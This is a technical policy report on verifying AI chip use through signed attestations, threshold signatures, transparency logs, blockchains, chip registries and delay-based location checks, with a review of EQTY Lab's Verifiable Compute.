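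The scheme offers no protection if the factory kept copies of the device keys. To address this, the draft proposes using Caliptra, the open root of trust that NVIDIA helped to found. Caliptra can derive a second identity key from the factory's secret and a random value that the owner burns into fuses on delivery. The factory does not know the random value and the owner should not know the factory's secret, so neither could compute the key alone. But a vendor and an owner in the same country might share what they know, so a rival state would want a further safeguard, such as having its own inspector add part of the random value.

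This approach requires visiting every chip, or at least having a trustworthy connection to it. The government must also run and protect a certifying authority for years. The draft leaves revocation out of scope and has no text yet on confidential computing.

Existing products differ in whether they support customers' own certificates. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that BlueField-3, a processor for network traffic, can store customers' certificate chains in extra slots. For the external root-of-trust chips covered by a related manual, NVIDIA supports only its own certificates.

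### Signing with three keys out of five

A group of states could also share one certifying authority through a threshold signature. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five parties each hold a share of a private key, and any three can sign. The mathematics rests on a curve. Let the private key be 7, and hide it in the formula

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five shares are the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so the first three holders could recover the key as

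3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 63 + 34 = 7

Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. The holders sign without ever bringing their shares together. Each computes part of a signature, and a program combines three parts into one ordinary signature. Verifiers can check it with existing software, and chips need no new circuits. For ECDSA, the elliptic-curve algorithm in NVIDIA's certificates, the holders have to exchange several rounds of messages to produce the parts.

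If each share has an independent chance q of theft in a given year, the chance that a thief collects at least three is

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 5 per cent, P is 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key. By the same formula, if each holder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, the group fails to sign 0.86 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that thefts and absences are independent. They would not be if all five holders used the same faulty software, or if three answered to one government. Suppose the United States and China each control two shares and a neutral state holds the fifth. Neither power can then forge or block a certificate alone, but either can do both with the neutral state's help. Both countries' intelligence services would therefore take an interest in whom that state employs and how well it secures its building.

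The five parties would have to generate a new root key jointly. Splitting NVIDIA's present one would not persuade a suspicious state, because NVIDIA could keep a copy of the whole key. The five could then certify the public keys of existing chips and keep the certificates in a database, without altering any hardware. Decisions would take longer, which matters most when a stolen key needs revoking. Requiring fewer parties to agree to a temporary hold would help, but it would also make it easier to harass an honest owner.

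### Publishing certificates and firmware

Vendors could also record every certificate and firmware version in a public, append-only log. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates. If NVIDIA had made two million GPUs of one model but the log held 2.1 million device certificates, the extra 100,000 would need an explanation. Logging firmware would make it hard to send one customer a version with a back door, because that version would either appear in the public log or fail verification.

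Logging does not prevent a false certificate. It helps expose one only if verifiers reject unlogged certificates and somebody compares the number logged with factory records, which a foreign state may be unable to see. The log would also reveal production volumes unless the vendor hid them, and hiding them would prevent the comparison. NVIDIA's reference service already lists the firmware and driver versions for which it has files, as the IETF page shows. Since NVIDIA can edit that list, outsiders would have to keep dated copies to notice if an entry was removed.

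### Replacing algorithms in finished chips

All these remedies fail if someone can compute private keys from public ones, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could do for ECDSA. The attacker would not need physical access to a chip, because every certificate contains a public key.

NVIDIA can easily change the keys of its online services. The certificate for the sample revocation answers was valid for three years, until October 2026. An ECDSA certificate on the IETF page, used for signing a network card's reference values, is valid until the end of 2039, but a 2024 draft from the US standards agency NIST would disallow ECDSA signatures after 2035. Device keys are the hardest to change, since their certificates may run to the year 9999 and the secrets are stored in fuses. Ansari, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, warns that when a cryptographic method built into hardware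 becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. NIST standardised one such scheme, ML-DSA, in 2024. At its highest security level, a signature takes 4,627 bytes, against 96 for the ECDSA version that NVIDIA uses. Reports can accommodate that size, since 100,000 signatures would fill less than half a gigabyte, but small circuits would find it harder to handle. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of security blocks across a chip. Each block has about 40,000 transistors for checking ECDSA signatures and a public key in permanent memory, and no update could change the transistors or the key.

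An existing GPU might get a partial fix. While ECDSA is still safe, new firmware could create a post-quantum key pair from the chip's secret, and the old device key could certify it. The government would have to record that certificate before anyone could forge one. But the chip's permanent code would still check firmware with the old algorithm, so an attacker who later broke that algorithm could load altered firmware. Buyers who expect to keep chips under an agreement into the late 2030s should ask for post-quantum firmware checks in the permanent code.

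### Keys that can stop a chip

Some proposals would use keys to control whether a chip may run a job. Ansari surveys schemes in which a large training run could start only after every party to an agreement, or a majority of a set of governments, had signed its approval. No prototype exists, and the designers have yet to settle who would manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not answer. If five governments all had to sign and each were independently unreachable 10 per cent of the time, 41 per cent of requests would stall, compared with 0.86 per cent if any three signatures were enough. A government could also block a rival's run for commercial advantage while claiming to act out of caution.

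Remote disabling usually works through licences that expire. In Petrie's design, each security block generates a nonce, checks a signed licence and adds the permitted amount of computation to an allowance. The block subtracts from the allowance as the chip works, and halts part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Researchers at the RAND Corporation describe a milder version that would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its performance. Anyone who stole the licensing key could keep every chip running indefinitely. If the licensor lost the key, every chip would eventually stop, and chips with the public key fixed in permanent memory could not be switched to a new key.

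The main objection is about sovereignty. A state whose hospitals, banks and army run on licensed chips would need a foreign key holder's consent to keep the chips working. Few states could use their own chips instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Ansari calls the objection political rather than technical, and expects many states to find such concentrated power unacceptable.

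One reply is to divide the authority among several jurisdictions, though Ansari notes that nobody has designed this in detail. Whether chips run or stop by default matters as much as how many states must sign. If chips stop unless three of five states renew their licences, any three can halt a country's computing by doing nothing. If chips instead run until three states sign an order to stop, halting them takes a deliberate act, but an owner can defeat the order by disconnecting the chips. Both a covert adversary and any honest state worried about blackmail would prefer the second arrangement.

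O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They argue that reliable controls inside chips might let exporters sell to countries they would otherwise refuse, but concede that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing restrictions, and that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance. Gomes, who also favours controls in hardware, wants a multilateral body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This would address the complaint about American control only if the body held the keys instead of NVIDIA.

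States could also leave out the switch. Checking the five claims about the company's 100,000 chips requires only evidence, and a key that signs reports cannot stop a chip. A state that agreed to attestation alone would still risk a false revocation, but its chips would keep running while it disputed the revocation.

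## What a shared ledger adds to signed records

A signed report is useful as evidence only while somebody keeps it. The company with 100,000 chips might discard an inconvenient report. The government can keep its own copies, but it would struggle to convince a third state that it had not selected only the damaging ones. Nobody can change a report's text without invalidating the chip's signature, but whoever stores a collection of reports can drop some of them, and whoever holds a stolen key can add new ones with old dates. A ledger makes it harder to drop or backdate entries without leaving evidence, though how much harder depends on who keeps the ledger.

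Suppose each chip sends one signed report an hour. The 100,000 chips then produce 2.4 million reports a day, or about 28 a second.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest ledger is a hash chain. For each new report dᵢ, the record-keeper computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(dᵢ))

so that every hash depends on all the reports before it. If the keeper later alters or deletes report 500, hash 500 changes and so does every later one. A government that wrote down the last hash at midnight can expose the change by recomputing the day's chain.

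Checking a single report this way is wasteful. To prove that the day's first report is in the chain, the keeper has to send the hashes of all the others, about 77 megabytes in total.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the reports in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains. For four reports A, B, C and D, the calculation is

a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

g = H(a ‖ b), h = H(c ‖ d)

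root = H(g ‖ h)

A change to any report changes the root. To prove that C is in the tree, the keeper supplies only d and g, which make up an inclusion proof. The government hashes C to get c, joins c to d to get h, joins g to h, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The keeper cannot produce an inclusion proof for a report outside the tree without finding two inputs that share a hash.

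Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a tree of n reports needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For 2.4 million reports that is 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 704 bytes. Ten million chips would send about 2,800 reports a second, or 240 million a day. That is a hundred times as many reports, but a proof would need only six more hashes, for a total of 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

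The keeper needs to publish only the root, which is 32 bytes long no matter how many reports it covers. The reports can stay in private storage, but someone still has to keep them safe, because a lost report can't be reconstructed from the root.

### Consistency proofs and witnesses

As new reports arrive, the root changes, and a dishonest keeper could quietly leave out some of January's reports when building February's tree. A consistency proof exposes this. Suppose the government holds the root of the four-report tree and the keeper adds E and F. The new root is

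new root = H(old root ‖ i), where i = H(H(E) ‖ H(F))

The keeper sends i. The government joins it to the old root, hashes the result and checks that it matches the new root. If the keeper had changed anything in A to D, the two would not match. Trees of less convenient sizes need longer proofs, but *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit of log₂ n, rounded up, plus one hash. After a year the log would hold 876 million reports, and a consistency proof would take at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

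Their document specifies a transparency log for website certificates, a revised and still experimental version of the system that browsers rely on to expose false certificates. Anyone can submit a certificate, and the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period. If the certificate isn't added in time, the timestamp is evidence against the log. Organisations called monitors download every new entry, rebuild the root and look for certificates that nobody should have issued. A false certificate could be in use for two days before monitors can see it if the log has a day to add entries and may also serve a root that is a day old.

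A log for chip reports could work the same way. It would need an admission rule, since anyone could otherwise flood it with junk. Laurie and colleagues have logs accept only certificates whose chain ends in an approved root. The equivalent rule would admit only reports that trace back to the root key of NVIDIA or another approved authority.

A dishonest keeper could also maintain two trees, showing the United States one that contains an awkward report and China one that does not. Each government would receive valid proofs as long as it looked only at its own version. This is why Laurie and colleagues say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could catch the keeper by comparing the signed roots they received, but the specification does not define how to do this.

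Outside witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that remembers the last root it approved. When the keeper publishes a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof, checks it and adds its own signature. The government then accepts a root only if at least t of the w witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the keeper would need

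2t − w

witnesses to sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, three of them would have to cheat. With a threshold of three, one cheat would be enough. A high threshold also makes the log easier to stall, since at four out of five, any two witnesses can freeze it by not responding.

A witness stores one root hash, checks about a kilobyte at a time and never sees a report, so a university or a small neutral state could serve as one. Because it never sees the reports, a witness cannot tell whether they are true or whether the ledger's keeper refused to enter one.

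Laurie and colleagues do not allow a log to change its hash function, so if the function becomes unsafe, the keeper has to freeze the log and start a new one. An agreement meant to last for decades should provide for this and have witnesses sign the frozen log's final root with an algorithm that is still safe.

### Consensus among several record-keepers

One organisation still decides what enters a witnessed log. In a blockchain, several organisations hold copies of the record and agree on each new batch of entries, called a block. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so the blocks form a hash chain. In most designs, each block also contains a Merkle root of its entries.

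A permissioned blockchain has a fixed list of members. *SoK* (Kathia, Tasca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that combines AI with these blockchains, names Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance as the protocol that inspired many of them.

1. One member acts as leader. It proposes a block and sends it to the others.
2. Each member checks that the entries follow the rules, then signs a vote for that block in that position.
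3. A member that has collected enough matching votes signs a second vote to confirm it.
4. Once a member has enough second votes, it treats the block as final.
5. If the leader goes silent or sends different blocks to different members, the others replace it.

A network of 3f + 1 members can tolerate f members that lie or fail if each block needs 2f + 1 votes. With seven members, f is 2 and a block needs five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three members. If at most two members are dishonest, at least one of those three is honest and will not vote for two conflicting blocks, so the two blocks cannot both get five votes.

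The guarantee fails if a third member joins the two dishonest ones. Those three can halt the ledger by refusing to vote, because the other four cannot supply the five votes needed. If they can also stop messages between the honest members, they can approve one block with two honest members and a conflicting block with the other two. Five colluding members can write whatever they like without blocking any messages.

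A public blockchain lets anyone take part, so it cannot rely on one vote per participant, because one participant could pose as thousands. Under proof-of-work, participants race to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds the next block. The others accept the chain that took the most work. A block is never strictly final, but it becomes harder to reverse as more blocks follow it. Under proof-of-stake, a participant's influence depends on how much of the system's currency it has deposited, and it can lose the deposit if it votes for conflicting blocks. Either way, an attacker has to acquire a large share of the computing power or the currency. This protects well against thieves, but less well against a state that cares more about the record than about the money.

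### Who can interfere with the record

The four designs differ in who can tamper with the collection of reports. In all four, the chip's signature protects the text of each report, so altering the record usually means deleting reports or replacing them with others signed with a stolen key.

| Design | Alter old entries | Withhold or reorder new entries | Show different versions | If record-keepers collude |
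|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed database | The operator can, and can sign the changed version | The operator can | The operator can | The operator needs no accomplice |
| Transparency log with witnesses | The operator would fail the next consistency check | The operator can refuse or delay entries and chooses their order | The operator needs enough witnesses to sign both versions | The operator and those witnesses can keep two histories going until somebody compares them |
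| Permissioned blockchain | More than two-thirds of members can agree on a new history | A leader can delay or reorder entries until the others replace it | A third or more of members can, if they also keep the honest ones apart | A third or more can halt the ledger, and more than two-thirds control it |
| Public blockchain | Whoever controls most of the computing power, or enough of the deposits, can replace recent blocks | Whoever produces a block chooses its entries, but a later producer can add those left out | An attacker would have to cut a user off from the rest of the network | A large enough group can exclude entries or reverse recent ones |

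A saved root or block hash is useful evidence under any of these designs. Even with a signed database, a government that stored yesterday's hash can detect whether the operator has since changed the records it covers. If the operator signed that hash, the government can prove the change to others. A covert adversary that runs a ledger therefore risks being caught whenever it tampers with records, because it cannot know who saved a hash.

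The label "blockchain" guarantees little. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that many projects are "decentralized in name only", meaning that a few parties control them in practice. They also report that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while some other blockchains have had repeated ones. A verifier has to check who runs the machines that vote on new entries, and how many of those machines have the same owner, fall under the same government or run the same software.

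### Do rival states need a blockchain?

A blockchain is most attractive when the parties will not accept any single record-keeper. China and the United States, for example, would each object to a log run by a company or government on the other side. Either could put pressure on a neutral host, which could also be hacked. A permissioned blockchain lets the states keep the record together without putting one of them in charge. Kathia and colleagues describe the same appeal in federated learning, where several organisations train a model without pooling their data and the ledger replaces a trusted coordinator.

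Shared control also helps protect companies from having their reports refused. If one party kept the log, it could reject a company's reports and then accuse the company of failing to report. In a seven-member blockchain with at most two hostile members, the others could replace a leader that did this.

However, two witnessed logs, one run by the United States and the other by China, could provide much the same protection. The company would send every report to both, and each state would act as a witness for the other's log. If one state refused to record a report, the company could point to the entry in the other log. Certificate Transparency takes a similar precaution by having websites present timestamps from several logs, which makes it harder for a certificate authority to get away with colluding with just one.

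Two logs cannot settle conflicts. If an owner sells the same chip to two buyers and the logs list the sales in different orders, someone has to decide which sale counts. Consensus produces a single order, which is why proposals for chip ownership registries often use blockchains. Hourly reports rarely conflict in this way, and their order hardly matters because each contains a nonce that the government chose at a known time.

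Consensus also adds delay, raises operating costs and creates new points of attack, according to Kathia and colleagues. For rival states, membership may be the bigger problem, because any bloc that holds three of seven votes can stop the ledger for everyone. In the two-log scheme, a state that shuts down its own log leaves the other running.

Two witnessed logs therefore seem sufficient for storing chip reports, while a blockchain seems easier to justify for recording transfers of ownership. Practical experience is limited. Kathia and colleagues reviewed 53 peer-reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found none that demonstrated deployment at production scale. Allen and colleagues found that mainstream AI developers had not yet adopted decentralised governance.

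The two approaches can also be combined by keeping the reports in a log and putting only the log's root on a blockchain, which is called anchoring. Everyone who reads the blockchain sees the same root, so the log's keeper can't show different roots to different governments. Someone still has to check the consistency proof between each anchored root and the next, because the blockchain accepts any 32 bytes as a root.

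### False and missing entries

The members of a blockchain can agree only that they received a statement and that its signature is valid. An entry in any of these designs can still be false, even if its hash matches.

Members can screen entries before accepting them. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (2024), which proposes a network called Atoma for running AI on many owners' machines, suggests that a committee of nodes could vote on whether each posted attestation is valid. Such a committee would reject a report with a bad signature or a revoked certificate, but it would accept a genuine report from a borrowed chip or a correctly signed log that describes a training run as a weather simulation. Adding members would not reveal more about the chip, because they would all check the same signature.

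Blockchain developers face the same limit whenever they need outside data. They use an oracle, a program that fetches the data and verifies its source. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

Logs of website certificates catch false ones because a website's owner can recognise a certificate it never requested and has a reason to look, since a false certificate threatens its users. With AI chips, the only party that knows an entry is false may be the company that made it, which often has a reason to hide it. NVIDIA could still recognise a chip number it never issued, and a company that lent out 5,000 chips might notice them in someone else's list. But nobody outside the company that made the entry would naturally notice a false description of a job.

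A government therefore has to test such entries against other evidence, such as an inspection or a repeat of the computation. *EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks a language model's output by repeating the computation. The operator runs the model, signs and encrypts the request and the response, and publishes the encrypted log, which prevents it from changing its answer later. For a limited time, anyone watching can ask for a second run inside a trusted execution environment. The model's software is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, and a different result on the second run shows that the original answer was false.

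A permanent record of a false statement is still useful. If an inspector learns in March that hall 1 stood empty in January, the company cannot deny having claimed otherwise. Before signing a false statement, a covert adversary has to consider that any future inspection could expose it.

Missing entries are harder to deal with, because a Merkle tree can prove that it contains a report but has no record of one that nobody submitted. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could hide or delete a record of work, or that a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. The government can notice when a listed chip fails to report, but it needs evidence from outside the ledger to find 5,000 chips in an unlisted building.

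### EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute

One commercial product, EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute, already combines chip attestations with a blockchain. EQTY Lab (2024) announced it in December 2024 for servers with Intel's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's H100 or H200 GPUs. It uses Hedera, a ledger that assigns an agreed order and time to each message it receives. According to EQTY Lab and Hedera (2024), the system works in four steps.

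1. The customer runs an AI job inside a trusted execution environment that covers the CPU and the GPU.
2. EQTY Lab's "notary" software records the data and code that the job uses and produces signed attestations.
3. The software compiles the attestations into a manifest, a file that can describe a whole sequence of steps from training to testing.
4. It anchors the manifest on Hedera, which gives it a timestamp.

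The security company NSFOCUS wrote in *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox* that only fingerprints of the records go onto Hedera, while customers can keep the full data in their own systems. This is a second-hand account, but it matches the usual way of anchoring. Hedera's announcement is less clear because it mentions both anchoring a manifest and logging each computation.

The choice between entering each report separately and anchoring one root an hour affects cost more than capacity. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) claims more than 10,000 transactions a second for the network, which would cover even the 2,800 reports a second from 10 million chips. NSFOCUS quoted a fee of about $0.0001 per message in 2025, though it may have changed since. At that fee, entering 2.4 million reports a day separately would cost $240 a day, while anchoring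 one root an hour would cost less than a cent a day.

A council of large companies, including Dell, backs Hedera's network, which may reassure a bank. But a Chinese regulator would want to know how many council members are subject to American law and how many acting together could halt the network. Hedera's announcement does not give either number.

The most detailed public demonstration is *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025), a talk by an EQTY Lab employee. Morrison showed records for MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs images from scans of people's brain activity. The manifest covered training, tuning, benchmarks and inference but left out the details of the model and the data, so an auditor could check the benchmark results without repeating the work or receiving private information. Morrison also said the records verified that the computation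 took place on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. The GPU's report has no field for location, so the location must come from another source, which she did not name. Anchoring the record in a shared ledger would expose any later change to the stated location but would not make it more reliable.

Other deployments are known mainly from press releases. EQTY Lab (2025) announced that the system had run on Blackwell GPUs at SCAN, a British cloud provider, and that the consultancy Accenture "will be testing and deploying" it for public-sector customers. The crypto.news report *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera* describes a related product on NVIDIA's cloud service. The system's launch date is uncertain. EQTY Lab said in December 2024 that it had delivered the system to its first clients that month, but did not name them. Hedera dated the launch to early 2025 in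 one account and to 2026 in a later one.

EQTY Lab has since extended the technology to supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. EQTY Lab (2026) describes software that monitors agents from a separate NVIDIA network processor "at near-zero cost". The announcement does not mention Hedera, so it is unclear how much the newer product relies on a blockchain.

No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of Verifiable Compute. In a useful test, the laboratory would try to obtain a certificate for code that never ran, and would time the same job with and without the system. Without such a test, the two performance figures the company promotes are hard to interpret.

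The first is a speed-up of more than 400,000 times. EQTY Lab's release compares the system with "conventional methods", and Hedera's account compares it with "conventional cryptographic methods". Neither identifies the method or the job, or gives the measured times. The comparison may be with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check a computation mathematically without seeing its private data or trusting the hardware. These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra work that existing systems impose on the prover as "prohibitive".

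If that is the baseline, the speed comes from accepting a weaker guarantee. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes trusted execution environments as fast but dependent on trust in the hardware vendor, and *Confidential Computing Proofs*, a Microsoft publication, draws the same contrast. A hospital that trusts NVIDIA may gladly accept that trade, but a rival state that distrusts NVIDIA would lose the property it most needs, a guarantee that doesn't depend on trusting the vendor.

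The second figure is the system's compute cost, which Morrison put at "only 10% of the compute asset" and the published summary of her talk calls a 10 per cent compute overhead. The two descriptions could mean different things. For a company with 100,000 chips bought at $30,000 each, 10 per cent of the purchase price would be $300 million. If jobs instead took 10 per cent longer, the company would lose the work of about 9,000 chips. Morrison showed no measurement, and it is unclear whether the figure includes the slowdown from NVIDIA's confidential mode.

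### Can a timestamp protect old records?

Hedera offers a specific reason to anchor attestations. A timestamp shows when a record was made relative to known security flaws, so a verifier can trust records made before the discovery of a flaw or after its repair. The first half of this argument mixes up two dates. Let t be the time when the ledger received a report, a the time when an attacker was first able to exploit the flaw, and d the time when the flaw became public. The report is safe from that attacker if

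t < a

but Hedera's rule checks whether t < d. The two tests agree only if the attacker learned of the flaw no earlier than everyone else. Attackers have every reason to keep a flaw secret, and a state with thousands of chips can pay a laboratory to look for one.

In the earlier example, each chip reports on the first day of the month, a thief copied a device key on 15 June, and investigators discovered the theft on 10 September. Hedera's rule would accept the reports of 1 July, 1 August and 1 September because the ledger received them before the discovery, even though the thief could have signed any of them. The thief could not have signed the reports anchored from 1 January to 1 June. Another state can use the ledger to confirm this without trusting the government's copies, but only if the investigators can date the theft.

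Records made after a repair may also be unsafe. A firmware update can fix the flaw that let a thief copy a key, but the thief still has the key. Until NVIDIA revokes the key's certificate, the thief may be able to sign reports that appear to come from the repaired firmware. The verifier needs to know whether the flaw could have exposed keys and, if so, whether the chips have received new ones.

A timestamp also gives only the latest time the chip could have signed, so the verifier still needs a nonce to establish the earliest. If the government chooses a nonce at 9:00 and the ledger receives the hash of a report containing it at 9:05, someone with the key signed the report within those five minutes.

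When someone finds a flaw, a cautious verifier would look for other evidence to support every report made since the earliest date anyone could have exploited it. For a firmware bug, that might be the day the faulty version came out. For a flaw in the H100's permanent startup code, it would be the day the first H100 left the factory, so every report from an H100 would need other evidence.

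## Recording which chips exist, who owns them and where they are

A GPU's signed report contains the chip's unique number but not its owner or location. A chip registry would record each chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to destruction. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne sketch a simple version that would list each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the country or site where it runs. No government seems to keep such a registry for AI chips yet.

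### One chip's life in a registry

Take one of the GPUs on the company's list of 100,000. A registry could follow it through six events.

1. The chip factory signs a count of the working and scrapped chips from each silicon wafer. NVIDIA certifies the working chip's key and signs an entry linking that key to a serial number.
2. NVIDIA signs the chip over to a server maker, which countersigns when the chip arrives. The server maker and the company do the same at the next sale.
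3. The company installs the server and signs an entry naming the hall, to which it attaches a fresh attestation from the chip.
4. If the company resells the chip, it signs the transfer. The buyer asks the chip for a fresh attestation before countersigning.
5. If the chip breaks, the company and the repair firm both sign for the handover, and the company stays on record as the owner. A replacement GPU has a different key and needs its own entry. The broken one stays on the books until somebody accounts for it.
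6. At the end of the chip's life, the owner and an independent witness sign a record of its destruction, and NVIDIA revokes its certificate.

Requiring both the buyer and the seller to sign for a sale is safer than requiring only one signature, because their interests usually differ. The seller wants the chip removed from its account, and the buyer doesn't want to be responsible for a chip that never arrived. This protection fails when the two work together, for instance when a smuggler sells to a front company that it controls. The registry would then record the sale correctly without showing who really owns the buyer. Only checks on the buyer's identity and ownership could reveal that.

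A registry makes double claims and borrowed chips easier to catch. If a dealer sells the same GPU to two buyers, the registry rejects the second transfer because it already lists the first buyer as the owner. If a company pads its list with 5,000 GPUs borrowed from a friendly cloud provider, the registry still shows the provider as their owner.

Vanished chips show up through simple bookkeeping. For any owner,

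chips held = opening stock + chips received − chips handed over − chips destroyed

If the company starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 8,000, sells 3,000 and has 500 destroyed, it should hold 104,500. If only 104,200 respond to a challenge, it must account for the other 300. Some of those will be broken or switched off, so the government needs to see them.

The same calculation matters more at the factory. Suppose the factory processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips each, and reports 42,000 working chips. The other 18,000 should be in the scrap. If the registry started only at the first sale, nobody would notice if some of the chips reported as scrap actually worked and were secretly taken out of the factory.

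### Who should run it

Several proposals for governing AI include a chip registry, usually in a supporting role. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a system for checking that large training runs follow rules, in which inspectors examine a random sample of a company's chips. The sample is of little use if the company can leave chips off the list that inspectors draw from, so Shavit proposes a directory of chips and their owners. Chip-producing countries would monitor the supply chain and account for each chip, so that nobody could secretly buy more and then understate the total.

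The directory would cover only specialised data-centre chips. Gaming cards have slower links between them, so they are much less efficient for the largest training runs. Shavit also considers it ethically unacceptable to police what people do on their own computers.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to halt all training above a set amount of computation. Their tools for tracing chips include a global registry, a chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on buyers. They also suggest blockchain serialisation, giving each chip a number and recording its movements on a blockchain.

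The paper suggests this system but doesn't give enough detail to build it, because its purpose is to review existing proposals and organise them into one framework. Somebody would still have to decide which organisations approve entries, what happens when an owner loses its signing key, and how to keep the number attached to the chip.

For a domestic regulator or an exporter, a registry run by an agency looks better than a blockchain. An ordinary database could handle the volume: if ten million chips each changed hands once a year, the registry would receive about one transfer every three seconds. The agency could also correct mistakes and carry out court orders. When a bankrupt owner can't or won't sign its chips over to a creditor, someone must have the power to record the transfer anyway. The members of a blockchain could vote to give themselves that power, but they would then be doing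 the work of an agency more slowly.

Mobile phones offer a precedent that doesn't require a blockchain. According to Brass and Aarne, each handset sends the network a unique number, and the network refuses the connection if that number is on a central list of stolen phones.

Rival states have a better reason to use a blockchain, because neither would accept the other's record-keeper. But they would have to get companies in both countries to use it, and experience with other goods is discouraging. Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, a blockchain for shipping records, in early 2023, saying it had not achieved the industry-wide collaboration it needed.

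A compromise would let each state run its own registry and put only the registry's Merkle roots and cross-border sales on a shared ledger. Each export would have to match an import recorded by the other state, and domestic sales would stay under domestic law.

### Tying the record to the chip

A registry tracks chips by their identification numbers, so a cheat will try to separate the number from the chip. Phone thieves have done this for years by rewriting a handset's identification number. There are four common ways to tie a number to its chip.

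| Bond | What it adds | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Anyone can read it without special equipment | Print the same number on another chip |
| Device key | A chip can prove its identity from a distance | Extract the key, or forward the challenge to a chip elsewhere |
| Tamper-evident seal | An inspector can see whether anyone has opened the server since the last visit | Copy the seal, or put the wrong chip inside before the inspector applies it |
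| Inspection | A person can compare the record with the object | Move chips before the visit, or show only some of the buildings |

The bonds work best together. Suppose an inspector wants to check that the eight GPUs in a server are the eight in the registry. If she sends a nonce over the company's network, the server could forward it to GPUs in another country. She can instead disconnect the server from the network, plug in her own laptop and send the nonce through that. If the nonce comes back signed with all eight registered keys, the chips are in the server, unless a hidden radio is relaying the nonce to chips elsewhere.

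She can then seal the server, and on later visits check the seal instead of repeating the test. Repairs make this laborious. If one in 20 of the company's 12,500 servers needs opening each year, someone will have to replace 625 seals a year. The government could authorise repair firms to replace them, but it would then have to trust those firms.

### Measuring location by delay

Inspections are infrequent, so a verifier would also want proof of a chip's location between them. Satellite navigation is unreliable for this because, as Brass and Aarne note, anyone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often can't get through data centre walls. Newer satellite signals carry digital signatures, but a company could still receive them with an antenna in the permitted country and pass them to a chip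 abroad.

Most proposals therefore rely on delay. The verifier sets up a landmark, a server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light,

d ≤ v × T / 2

where d is the distance to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and T is the time between sending the nonce and receiving the reply. The division by two is there because the signal makes the trip twice. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. In optical fibre the speed is about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The landmark measures both moments on its own clock, so the company can't cheat by setting its clock wrong.

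The larger figure is the safe one because a determined cheat could use radio or laser links, which carry signals through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

Suppose an exporter has approved a data centre in Singapore, but the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light, a query from a landmark server in Singapore and the chip's reply would together take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner cannot make the chip look nearer, because delaying the reply or sending it through a VPN or another server can only make the chip look farther away.

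A fast reply is therefore strong evidence. Network congestion can delay a reply even when the chip is where its owner says it is, so a slow reply proves little. The exporter should respond to one by measuring again, and then by sending an inspector.

#### Where the method can fail

The formula gives a maximum distance to whatever holds the key. If a laboratory extracts the chip's key and uses it on a computer in Singapore, every reply will arrive on time while the chip works in Shenzhen. An anonymous technical outline that builds on Brass and Aarne's work and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a related weakness. Most AI chips cannot exchange messages with landmarks themselves, so a CPU does it for them. If the landmark timed only an ordinary ping to that CPU, the GPU could be anywhere. To prevent this, the CPU must relay signatures that only the GPU can make.

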